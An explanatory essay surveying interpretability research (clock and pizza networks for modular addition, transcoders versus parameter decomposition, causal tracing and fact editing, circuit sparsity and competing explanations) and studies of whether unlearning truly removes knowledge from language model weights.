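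The two networks also responded differently to the loss of information. With three circles, the ordinary transformer still got every sum right, while the constant-attention transformer's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With a single circle, the constant-attention transformer's accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as expected from the pizza algorithm, but the ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The extra circles help because numbers opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another.

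### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and pizza networks have more in common than this. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the input to the hidden units in the first layer. If a unit shifts the angles A and B of the two numbers by the same amount φ before adding their cosines, its input is

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ) = cos φ (cos A + cos B) − sin φ (sin A + sin B).

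The two sums in brackets are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint, so every such unit depends only on the midpoint. Together, the units represent each pair of numbers as a point on a disc. If the two shifts vary independently across units, the layer keeps both positions on the circle, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

A clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released had the disc. Within a group of units that used the same spacing, two directions explained more than 99% of the variation, as in the pizza network. Across hundreds of trained networks, units in the two designs responded most strongly to very similar pairs of inputs, though the remaining difference was statistically significant. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

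This is good evidence that the first layers are alike, but it doesn't explain why the two networks respond so differently when they have only a few circles. The 99% figure is an average over all pairs of inputs. For opposite numbers, the midpoint is near the centre of the disc, so the remaining 1% could determine the answer. Removing that 1% from the clock network and testing it on opposite numbers would show whether it does.

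McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, look for similarity in the whole network's strategy. They compare this strategy to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, though several numbers fit each remainder alone.

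The trained networks do something similar with circles, even though 59 is prime and so provides no smaller remainders. On the circle where neighbouring numbers are 3 positions apart, an answer that is wrong by 20 lands one position from the right answer, because 3 × 20 is one more than 59. Its clock score is 0.994, compared with 1 for the right answer. On the circle with a spacing of 17, the same wrong answer scores only 0.08. The right answer has the highest total when the scores from several circles are added.

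McCracken and colleagues found that the number of different spacings grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, the number one divides by to get the remainder. They also replaced hidden units with simple waves fitted to them, usually without reducing accuracy. On this account, the clock and pizza algorithms are two ways to carry out one step of the same strategy.

However, the strategy requires little more than that units respond in waves with several spacings and suitable shifts. The proof that a unit fits the strategy applies to any such unit, so the description would cover a wide range of detailed mechanisms. It is also unclear how many solutions the strategy leaves out. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks also learned the task,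 but some arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

The answer to whether the clock and pizza networks compute in the same way changes with what we compare:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers to all the sums | The same |
| Strategy of the whole network | The same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Inputs to the first hidden layer | Nearly the same, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
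| Accuracy with only three circles | 100% for the clock network, 91.4% for the pizza network |

A coarser description is therefore useful to the extent that the networks it groups together respond alike to the changes we care about, but it isn't inherently more correct than a finer one. The difference between the clock and pizza algorithms matters to someone who plans to remove parts of a network, but not to someone who only wants to know whether it can add.

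### Connections or movement through state space?

Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement about brains. CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), a proposal for a conference session, contrasts the Sherringtonian tradition, which explains cognition through the actions of single neurons, with the newer Hopfieldian one, which explains it through representational spaces. They are named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, and John Hopfield, the namesake of Hopfield networks.

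A Sherringtonian explanation of a decision traces signals from one neuron to the next and describes what each neuron does to them. A Hopfieldian explanation treats the activity of a whole population as a point in a space and describes how the point moves, for example towards one of two regions that correspond to two choices. The neurons and their connections still produce the movement, but which neurons they are is secondary. In artificial-network terms, the first is about parameters and the computation graph, and the second is about trajectories.

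For the two-cell loop, the Sherringtonian explanation is that each cell excites the other, with strengths of, say, 4 and 0.5. The Hopfieldian explanation is that the joint state has two attractors. The main advantage of the Hopfieldian explanation is that it covers all three working loops, but it doesn't predict which of them will lose the bit when something subtracts 0.13 from every input.

A full Hopfieldian account, like the trajectory account of recurrent networks, would cover the paths under every input, including this subtraction. The equal and unequal loops then have different sets of attractors, so the account distinguishes them. But the description becomes more detailed with each input or disturbance it has to cover, and it loses some of the generality that made it appealing.

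### What can a wiring diagram predict?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It contains less information than the weights of an artificial network, which include the exact strength of every connection. A single wiring diagram may therefore be compatible with many kinds of activity, which is the reverse of the difficulty with weights, where many different sets may produce the same computation.

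A wiring diagram of the loop would show that the two cells excite each other, but without a and b we couldn't tell whether the loop stores a bit. We could find out by recording cell 1 alone. While its activity is low, it is multiplied by ab every two steps, which gives us the product. The level at which it settles (0.94, 0.82 or 0.44) then distinguishes the three working loops. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* summarises theoretical work that reaches a similar conclusion for larger networks, that wiring often fails to determine the activity but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can determine it.

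Wiring can still narrow the possibilities a great deal. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used the fruit fly's connectome to restrict the connections in an artificial network. According to the same summary, such networks accurately predict neural responses in dozens of experimental conditions with only a few free parameters. This is impressive evidence that connections matter, but it doesn't show that wiring alone is enough, because the free parameters supply some of what the connectome leaves out.

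Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, worked more directly from the connections. He used the structure of the fly's optic lobe to predict that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing form and encode the local orientation of what the fly sees. These predictions about function are specific, but testing them requires recordings from the cells.

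Researchers can also draw conflicting conclusions from the fly's wiring. Studies of the connectome as a graph found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread easily through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* added a model of how activity changes over time and found small, largely independent groups of neurons, so stimulating one group had little effect on the rest. The paper notes that experimenters will need to perturb real neurons to learn how well information spreads across the brain.

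## Do analyses of weights and analyses of activations find the same mechanisms?

Researchers can read all of an artificial network's weights and record all its activations, which gives them far more data than a connectome provides, but they still have to decide how to divide the network into mechanisms. Single neurons, attention heads and layers are poor units for this, because each can take part in several computations and one computation can involve many of them. One approach defines a mechanism as a pattern of activity that recurs on certain inputs, and another defines it as a part of the weights that the network needs on certain inputs.

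### Dividing the activations

A sparse autoencoder, like those Venhoff and colleagues used to sort reasoning into categories, shows which directions make up an activation state but not how the network computed it. A transcoder goes further by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input. It does this with a large dictionary of simple units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, while a latent in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs.

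If the transcoder replaces the MLP, we can trace how one latent influences another. An attribution graph does this for a single prompt, and the graph changes with the prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, and its edges are estimates of how much each one contributes to later latents and to the output.

This approach assumes that a few latents are enough for any input, and that a transcoder whose output nearly matches the MLP's computes that output in nearly the same way. The second assumption is riskier. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that a transcoder has a different mathematical form from the layer it imitates, so its latents are hard to relate to the actual weights. They also describe feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. In the extreme case, a transcoder could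 have one latent for every training example, memorising the data without finding any general pattern.

### Dividing the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which divides the weights themselves. It treats all the weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and writes this as a sum of lists of the same length:

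θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component P can include weights from any layer. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, one component could cover all of them. Training adjusts the components to reduce three penalties:

| Penalty | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components |
| Minimality | The change in the output when the network runs with only the few components that matter most for that input |
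| Simplicity | The total of \|λ\|ᵖ over the active components, where each λ is the strength of one connection in a singular value decomposition and p is between 0 and 1 |

The method chooses components for the minimality penalty by using gradients to estimate how much the output depends on each one. The simplicity penalty favours matrices with few connections. If p is 0.5, the penalty is 2 for two connections of strength 1 and 1.19 for one connection of strength 1.414, although the total squared size is the same in both cases.

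Without the simplicity penalty, the whole network could count as a single component, which would be perfectly faithful and would never require a second. The minimality penalty prevents each weight from being its own component.

A small network shows what the method looks for. It squeezes three inputs into two numbers and then tries to recover them:

output = max(0, WᵀWx)

The columns of W are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). If the first input is 1 and the others are 0, WᵀWx is (1, −0.5, −0.5) and the output is (1, 0, 0). The output stays the same if we set the other two columns to zero, so the network needs only the first column for this input. The natural components are therefore three matrices with one column each. Singular value decomposition would find at most two components, because W has only two rows.

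In this case, the two approaches should agree. Each component writes in one direction of the two-number hidden state, and a successful sparse autoencoder would find the same three directions.

Braun and colleagues tested two networks of this kind, one that compresses five inputs into two numbers and one that compresses 40 into ten. The components they found pointed almost exactly along the columns of W, with cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996 respectively, but were about 11% and 6% too short. The smaller network was difficult to decompose and required a change to how the method estimates importance.

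They then trained a network with 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions of the form x + max(0, x), one for each input. The method found a component for every function, although each neuron contributed to several functions. Removing half the components changed the output only slightly if the ones responsible for the current input were kept, but greatly if those were removed. Some components also partly computed a second function. When the team divided the neurons between two layers, the components spanned both layers, but more of them combined two functions.

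In all these tests, the researchers knew in advance which components to expect. Nobody knows this for a language model, so researchers have to judge a decomposition of one by other means.

### A language model in 10,000 parts

In the 2026 study, Goodfire, an interpretability company, decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the lookup table and the unembedding. It split the other 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, each a rank-one matrix. Only about 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of those, or 2.1%, at each token position.

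The new method, VPD, has a stricter test of which parts are unnecessary. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the apparently unnecessary parts together could miss that each one has an effect. VPD requires that unnecessary parts can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly. During training, it tries both random removals and removals chosen to do the most damage.

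| Subcomponents in use | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unnecessary ones reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it predicted text equally well. The loss of 2.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 18.9, compared with 15.0 for the original. The necessary parts reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but their predictions are worse by about as much as the original improved over the last 88% of its training. As a rough comparison, Braun and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for a sparse autoencoder that replaced the activations at just one layer of GPT-4.

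Deliberate attacks did far more damage. The researchers searched for the most harmful way to remove the supposedly unnecessary parts. The KL divergence between the original and changed outputs, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. The decomposition thus fails the strictest version of its own test. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but how much to require is then a matter of judgement.

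### Comparison with transcoders

Braun and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and used them to replace all four MLPs at once. For the same number of active parts, VPD increased the prediction loss less than the transcoders did, however the team counted the parts. This comparison gave VPD an advantage, because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's activations. When the team matched the training objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead, though it adapted less narrowly to its training objective than the transcoders did.

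To measure how coherent the parts were, the team showed a language model several texts that activated a part and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's parts scored about as well as those of ordinary transcoders if the team ignored importance values below 0.1. Increasing the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number hardly changed how many VPD used. Transcoders with larger dictionaries used more latents, and further checks indicated that they were splitting features.

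These results suggest that the two approaches can give similarly compact and coherent parts, but they don't show that the parts are the same. A more direct comparison would match each MLP subcomponent with the transcoder latent that writes in the most similar direction and check whether the two are active on the same tokens.

Within VPD itself, a subcomponent can be active without affecting the output. One subcomponent responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems". The model usually needs it only when a word such as "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, because it affects attention by matching other subcomponents that respond to those words. After "she" or "they", it is still active but usually makes no difference to the output. Its activity alone would suggest that it detects linking verbs, but its causal role is closer to detecting phrases such as "there is".

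Analyses of weights in attention layers also suggest different units from the individual heads that researchers usually choose. One head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers looking only at its attention pattern would call it a "previous-token head". VPD found a pair of subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens in several heads of that layer. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced this attention, while removing any other subcomponent of the same matrix had little effect. If mechanisms often span several heads, this could be one reason Quirke could not move a computation by transplanting a single head's output.

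### Finding a fact and changing it

We might expect the best place to change a fact to be the place where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model could no longer complete it. They then restored the original MLP outputs at a few neighbouring layers and measured how far the right answer recovered:

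tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

In this example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

They compared these tracing effects with the success of ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. They tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answered correctly before the edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

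| Information used to predict edit success | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% that the layer explained must come from the last layer being different. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, as well as erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it. The layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in these experiments, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2%. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is the task most like tracing itself.

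Both findings can hold because restoring a fact and overriding it are different tasks. Suppose four layers add 0, 5, 1 and 0 to the lead of "Seattle" over "Paris", for a total of 6. Tracing would correctly identify the second layer as the main source of the answer. But an edit that subtracts 10 at any of the four layers would put "Paris" ahead. In a real model, later layers also react to the change, so edits would work better at some layers than at others. Hase and colleagues similarly propose that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so.

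This also weakens the common practice of confirming where a mechanism is by editing the model there and checking that its behaviour changes. In a newer test, Braun and colleagues edited subcomponents that their model used to predict emoticons and changed its predictions as they intended. This is good evidence that they understood the effect of those weights, but it does not show that an edit elsewhere would have failed.

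### How much of the graph does one input use?

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition all work best if only a few parts matter for any one input. Two papers from the same group, within four months of each other, tried to measure how few parts matter and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (January 2026) studied 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Working backwards through the graph from the final state, they kept every edge whose contribution was larger than a threshold and set the others to zero. They then compared the resulting probabilities with those of the full model using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the full model gives Paris 70% and Rome 30%, and the reduced model gives each 50%, the distance is 0.2.

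The error fell roughly in proportion to the number of edges kept, and no small set of edges accounted for most of the reduction. In one model with 7 billion parameters, recovering the most likely token required about 30% of the graph. The researchers concluded that computation in language models is generally dense.

In May, Kervadec and colleagues changed how they chose edges. They divided each contribution by the total arriving at the same state, and kept adding the most important available edge until they reached a fixed number. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the edges were now enough to recover the most likely token, and 1% were enough to recover the top 40% to 60% of the probability. Getting beyond 60% required about ten times as many edges.

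The change in selection is probably the main reason for the difference. Suppose one state receives two contributions of size 1, and another receives 100 contributions of size 10. A threshold of 5 removes both contributions to the first state and keeps all 100 to the second. After dividing each contribution by its state's total, the first two count for 50% each and the others for 1% each. Texts were also twice as long in the May study, which makes the same number of edges a smaller fraction of the graph, but this effect is much too small to explain a 300-fold difference.

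The January result therefore showed only that one selection method could not find a small set of edges. The May figures are also upper limits, because a better method might find still smaller sets. The size of a contribution is only a rough guide to its causal effect, and setting edges to zero can produce internal states unlike those that normally occur in the model.

A small fraction of the edges can still account for a large part of the computation. For the 100-token graph with 5,022,103 edges described earlier, 0.1% is about 5,000 edges. In one of the May models, MLPs accounted for about 20% of the edges at this size. If the same were true here, the 5,000 edges would include 1,000 of the graph's roughly 3,100 MLP edges. Each MLP edge represents the work of a whole MLP on one token, while an attention edge only carries information from one token to another through one head. The graph looks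 extremely sparse mainly because more than 99% of its edges are attention edges.

The small set was also fairly similar from one text to the next. For pairs of unrelated inputs, about half of the components in either set were in both. Much of the set is therefore general machinery, like the lookup table in the link-following toy network, rather than specific to any one ability. Inputs tended to need more edges when their next token was rare or hard for the model to predict.

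### How many explanations fit one network?

Even if a small set of parts reproduces the output, other sets may do so equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

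This ambiguity can arise in a simple neuron that adds the two inputs. Its activation is 0 when both are off, 1 when only one is on, and 2 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and AND if it is between 1 and 2.

The team also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for their intermediate steps. They tested each candidate match with an interchange intervention, which changes a step in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checks whether both give the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

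As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it places few constraints on an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four gates. But in a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Language models perform a vast number of tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but they are also much larger, which might increase it.

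Some circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing, and choosing the smallest circuit would remove such duplicates. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because it is hard to justify rejecting an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. Another option is to accept several explanations if they all predict the network's behaviour and help to control it. But explanations that make the same predictions on ordinary inputs may make different predictions about what happens after part of the network is removed, as the clock and pizza accounts of addition did.

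### Can any algorithm match any network?

Matching an algorithm to a network requires a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network matches any algorithm if this map can be arbitrarily complicated.

An early state of an XOR network shows the danger. Suppose the state only numbers the four possible inputs, and later layers do the rest:

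| Inputs | State | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |

A map that turns states 0 and 3 into 0, and states 1 and 2 into 1, computes XOR itself, so the network appears to have already computed XOR when it has not yet done so. The match between the mapped states and the algorithm survives even interventions. If we change the state from 0 to 1, the later layers output 1, as the algorithm predicts.

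Researchers usually allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. This excludes the false match, because no single cut-off separates states 0 and 3 from states 1 and 2, but it could also exclude real mechanisms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, though it notes that no non-linear representation of a causal variable was then known in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the linear restriction, researchers have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

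Linear maps can mislead as well. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researcher is looking for. In one test, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The most restricted maps, which only rotate the activations, failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

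Other proposals restrict where a variable can be or how strongly a map can act. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) examines constructive abstraction, in which the researcher divides the network's variables into separate blocks and reads each variable of the algorithm from its own block. This gives every variable a location, but it would not rule out the false XOR match, which needs only one block. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot amplify their input. This should prevent a map from relying on a very faint signal, but there can still be more than one valid match. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component.

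Parameter decomposition is also constrained. Its parts must add up to the original weights, and the decomposition must hold up when many different combinations of parts are removed. The first requirement is weak by itself because any matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. The choice of decomposition therefore depends on the other penalties, and Braun and colleagues are not confident that theirs are the best ones. Repeating the decomposition from different random starting points would help test whether it consistently finds the same parts.

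## When a capability is trained away, is it still in the weights?

Examining a trained network's weights can produce several explanations that fit equally well. Another approach is to try to remove something from the weights and measure how much remains. Unlearning is training that aims to make a model lose some knowledge or skill. Unlike the fact edits described earlier, which replace one answer with another, unlearning aims to leave no answer. A model that has unlearned a subject may respond just like one that never knew it, yet relearn it much faster than the other model would learn it.

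### A test for what remains

The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949, training would have given a language model slightly different weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, say that unlearning has removed this fact only if the resulting weights no longer depend on which year was right:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

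Here Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable provides about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another and make the model unlearn all of them. They then train it briefly on 628 of the facts and test it on another 157. If unlearning only trained the model to avoid such answers, training on some of the facts may bring back the rest.

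Practice could also raise the score without old knowledge, for instance by teaching the model the question format. The control is therefore a model that never knew the facts and gets the same practice. Suppose the unlearned model improves from 30% to 75%. If the control also reaches 75%, practice explains the whole gain, but if it stays at 30%, the 45 points depend on something that unlearning left behind. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes this comparison for networks that store databases of linked facts, and counts only what the unlearned network recovers beyond the control.

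Deeb and Roger ran this control for one dataset, of invented people with random birth years. A model that had never learned the years scored at most 31.2% after practice, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. For facts from pretraining, the control would require training a large model again without those facts.

### How much comes back?

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. One raises the model's prediction error on the unwanted facts while preserving its performance on other text. Another, RMU, pushes the model's activations in a random direction when the unwanted subject comes up. The last trains the model on wrong answers. They measured success by the recovery rate:

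recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after practice / accuracy of the original model after the same practice

The rate was at least 88% for every method on facts from pretraining, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other tasks by no more than 5%. The facts included the years of historical events and answers from WMDP, a benchmark on hazardous knowledge.

This figure is a ratio of accuracies and does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, the recovery rate is 88%, but it falls to 83% after subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from each score. A model that only guessed would have an uncorrected rate of 31%. The correction is too small to change the conclusion that most of the knowledge survived, though without the control we can't rule out that better guessing contributed.

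For the invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning, recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods, close to what we would expect if the years were gone. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) likewise found that, averaged over eight methods, models that handle both images and text forget fine-tuned knowledge faster than pretrained knowledge. Unlearning tests that use recently taught facts may therefore make a method look better than it is.

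Deeb and Roger also checked that their test detects facts known to be present. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, until it answered 98% correctly, and then confined unlearning to the second half. The facts were still in the first half, but accuracy fell to 35%. Practice on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. Choosing among four equally likely options takes 2 bits, and a model with 83% accuracy must have at least

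2 + 0.83 log₂ 0.83 + 0.17 log₂ (0.17/3) ≈ 1.07 bits

of information about each answer. For the 31.2% of the model that never learned the years, the same formula gives 0.01 bits.

A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that the facts are gone. If they were still in the weights but each was stored in a different place, retraining on some might not recover the others.

Some newer methods do better, though on tests that are hard to compare with this one. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained unlearned models on the forgotten data itself, using TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts. Its method slowed relearning more than three older methods did, but the model still regained the facts faster than one retrained without them. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that facts removed with its method do not resurface in a benign setting, where later training isn't meant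 to restore them. This is a milder test than training on other forgotten facts.

### Same outputs, different weights

Unlearning methods usually aim to make a model's outputs match those of a model that never had the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a nearly perfect match would be enough to remove the knowledge.

"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" describes an experiment that began with two models of the same design. One was a bilingual model with 100 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the other was trained only on English. The researchers then trained the bilingual model to give the same next-token probabilities as the English-only model, on text in both languages, until the difference was close to zero. They also trained a new network, with random starting weights,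 to match the English-only model in the same way. Finally, they trained all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean at ten different learning rates, and recorded the best result across those rates at each stage of training.

| Network | Starting weights | Has it learned from Korean text before? | Relearning of Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-only model | Random | No | Slow |
| New copy of the English-only model | Random | Only by copying the English-only model's outputs | About as slow |
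| Bilingual model trained to match it | Those of the bilingual model | Yes | Much faster |

The same thing happened with a 300-million-parameter model that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

The two copies have the same architecture and teacher, and nearly the same outputs on the text used for copying, but they started from different weights. The bilingual model must therefore have kept something in its weights that did not show in its outputs on this text. Eight million tokens contain a lot of information about Korean, so fast relearning would prove little without the English-only model for comparison.

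A developer who wants to remove a capability doesn't usually have a model that never learned it, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with unlearned models as teachers. One unlearning method, MaxEnt, trains the model to give every token equal probability on the unwanted text. It raised the average prediction error (measured as cross-entropy) on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, but on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. These models use Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, for which exactly equal probabilities would produce an error of 12.45, so the teacher's outputs contained almost nothing about Korean for a student to copy.

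The unlearned models were then distilled, meaning that new networks were trained to copy their token probabilities. These students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data. Distillation used text in both languages, but unlearning needed only labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The student's resistance to relearning depends partly on how well the teacher has unlearned. In arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with MaxEnt scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. A teacher unlearned with RMU scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less than the MaxEnt student did, though still more than the RMU teacher.

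### Partial noise and its cost

Training a new network from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to replace and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. With α = β = 1, the network starts again from random weights.

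Shrinking the weights also works without noise. The shrinking alone erases nothing, since dividing by 1 − α would restore every weight. The damage presumably matters because distillation then has to rebuild the network, and the new weights only have to produce the teacher's outputs.

A larger α makes the model more resistant to relearning but requires more distillation before it regains the abilities it should keep. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the computation, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement. At α = 0.6, distillation took text equal to about 35% of the pretraining data for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. The strongest setting matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation. Lee and colleagues count training steps,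 so their figures exclude the computation used to run the teacher and to train the original model.

The method was less successful on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with 2 billion parameters. The team could distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount Google had used for pretraining. MMLU accuracy after repair fell from 55% to 49% at α = 0.25, to 37% at α = 0.35, and to the guessing level of 25% at α = 0.6, so they used α = 0.25. This slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but some other methods achieved a similar balance between removal and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, which is plausible given the results on small models, but they did not test a full-length distillation on Gemma.

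### Choosing the location during training

Developers can try to control where a network learns a capability during training. Each training example produces a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust every parameter. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) mask parts of this gradient so that chosen examples change mainly one region of the network. Deleting that region should then remove what the network learned from those examples.

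The first test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The fifth of the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland were treated as unwanted. The researchers added neurons to the model, routed learning from selected words in the unwanted stories to those neurons, and deleted them after training. They then retrained the model on 64 of the unwanted stories to see how well it resisted relearning. When every unwanted story was labelled, a model trained with those stories filtered out was the most resistant. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering, though it made the model worse at other stories.

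This advantage is probably due to absorption. Once the chosen region has useful features for forest stories, it also helps predict unlabelled forest stories. That leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so training does less to build the same features in the other parameters.

Cloud and colleagues also routed 20 words about virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP dimensions in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting those dimensions raised the prediction error by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the immediate damage was not specific to biology. Brief retraining on general text and two biology documents reversed most of the increase, but the removal partly lasted, with the error still 0.18 above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on general text.

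In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained their main model, which had 254 million parameters, on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only these reserved parameters. They trained on a tenth of the other articles with the reserved parameters switched off, and on the rest normally. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

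They compared this model with two trained on filtered data. A weak filter removed biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The team then trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

| Model | Steps to regain biology |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model after unlearning with RMU | 50 |
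| Weak filter | 325 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |
| Strict filter | 350 |

The masked model took seven times as long to relearn biology as the unlearned one, and about as long as models whose training data had been filtered to leave little or no biology. It was slightly worse at general knowledge, as if it had had 5% or 6% less training, so Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models stopped early at the same general performance. It still took about as long as the weakly filtered model. However, its error on biology fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

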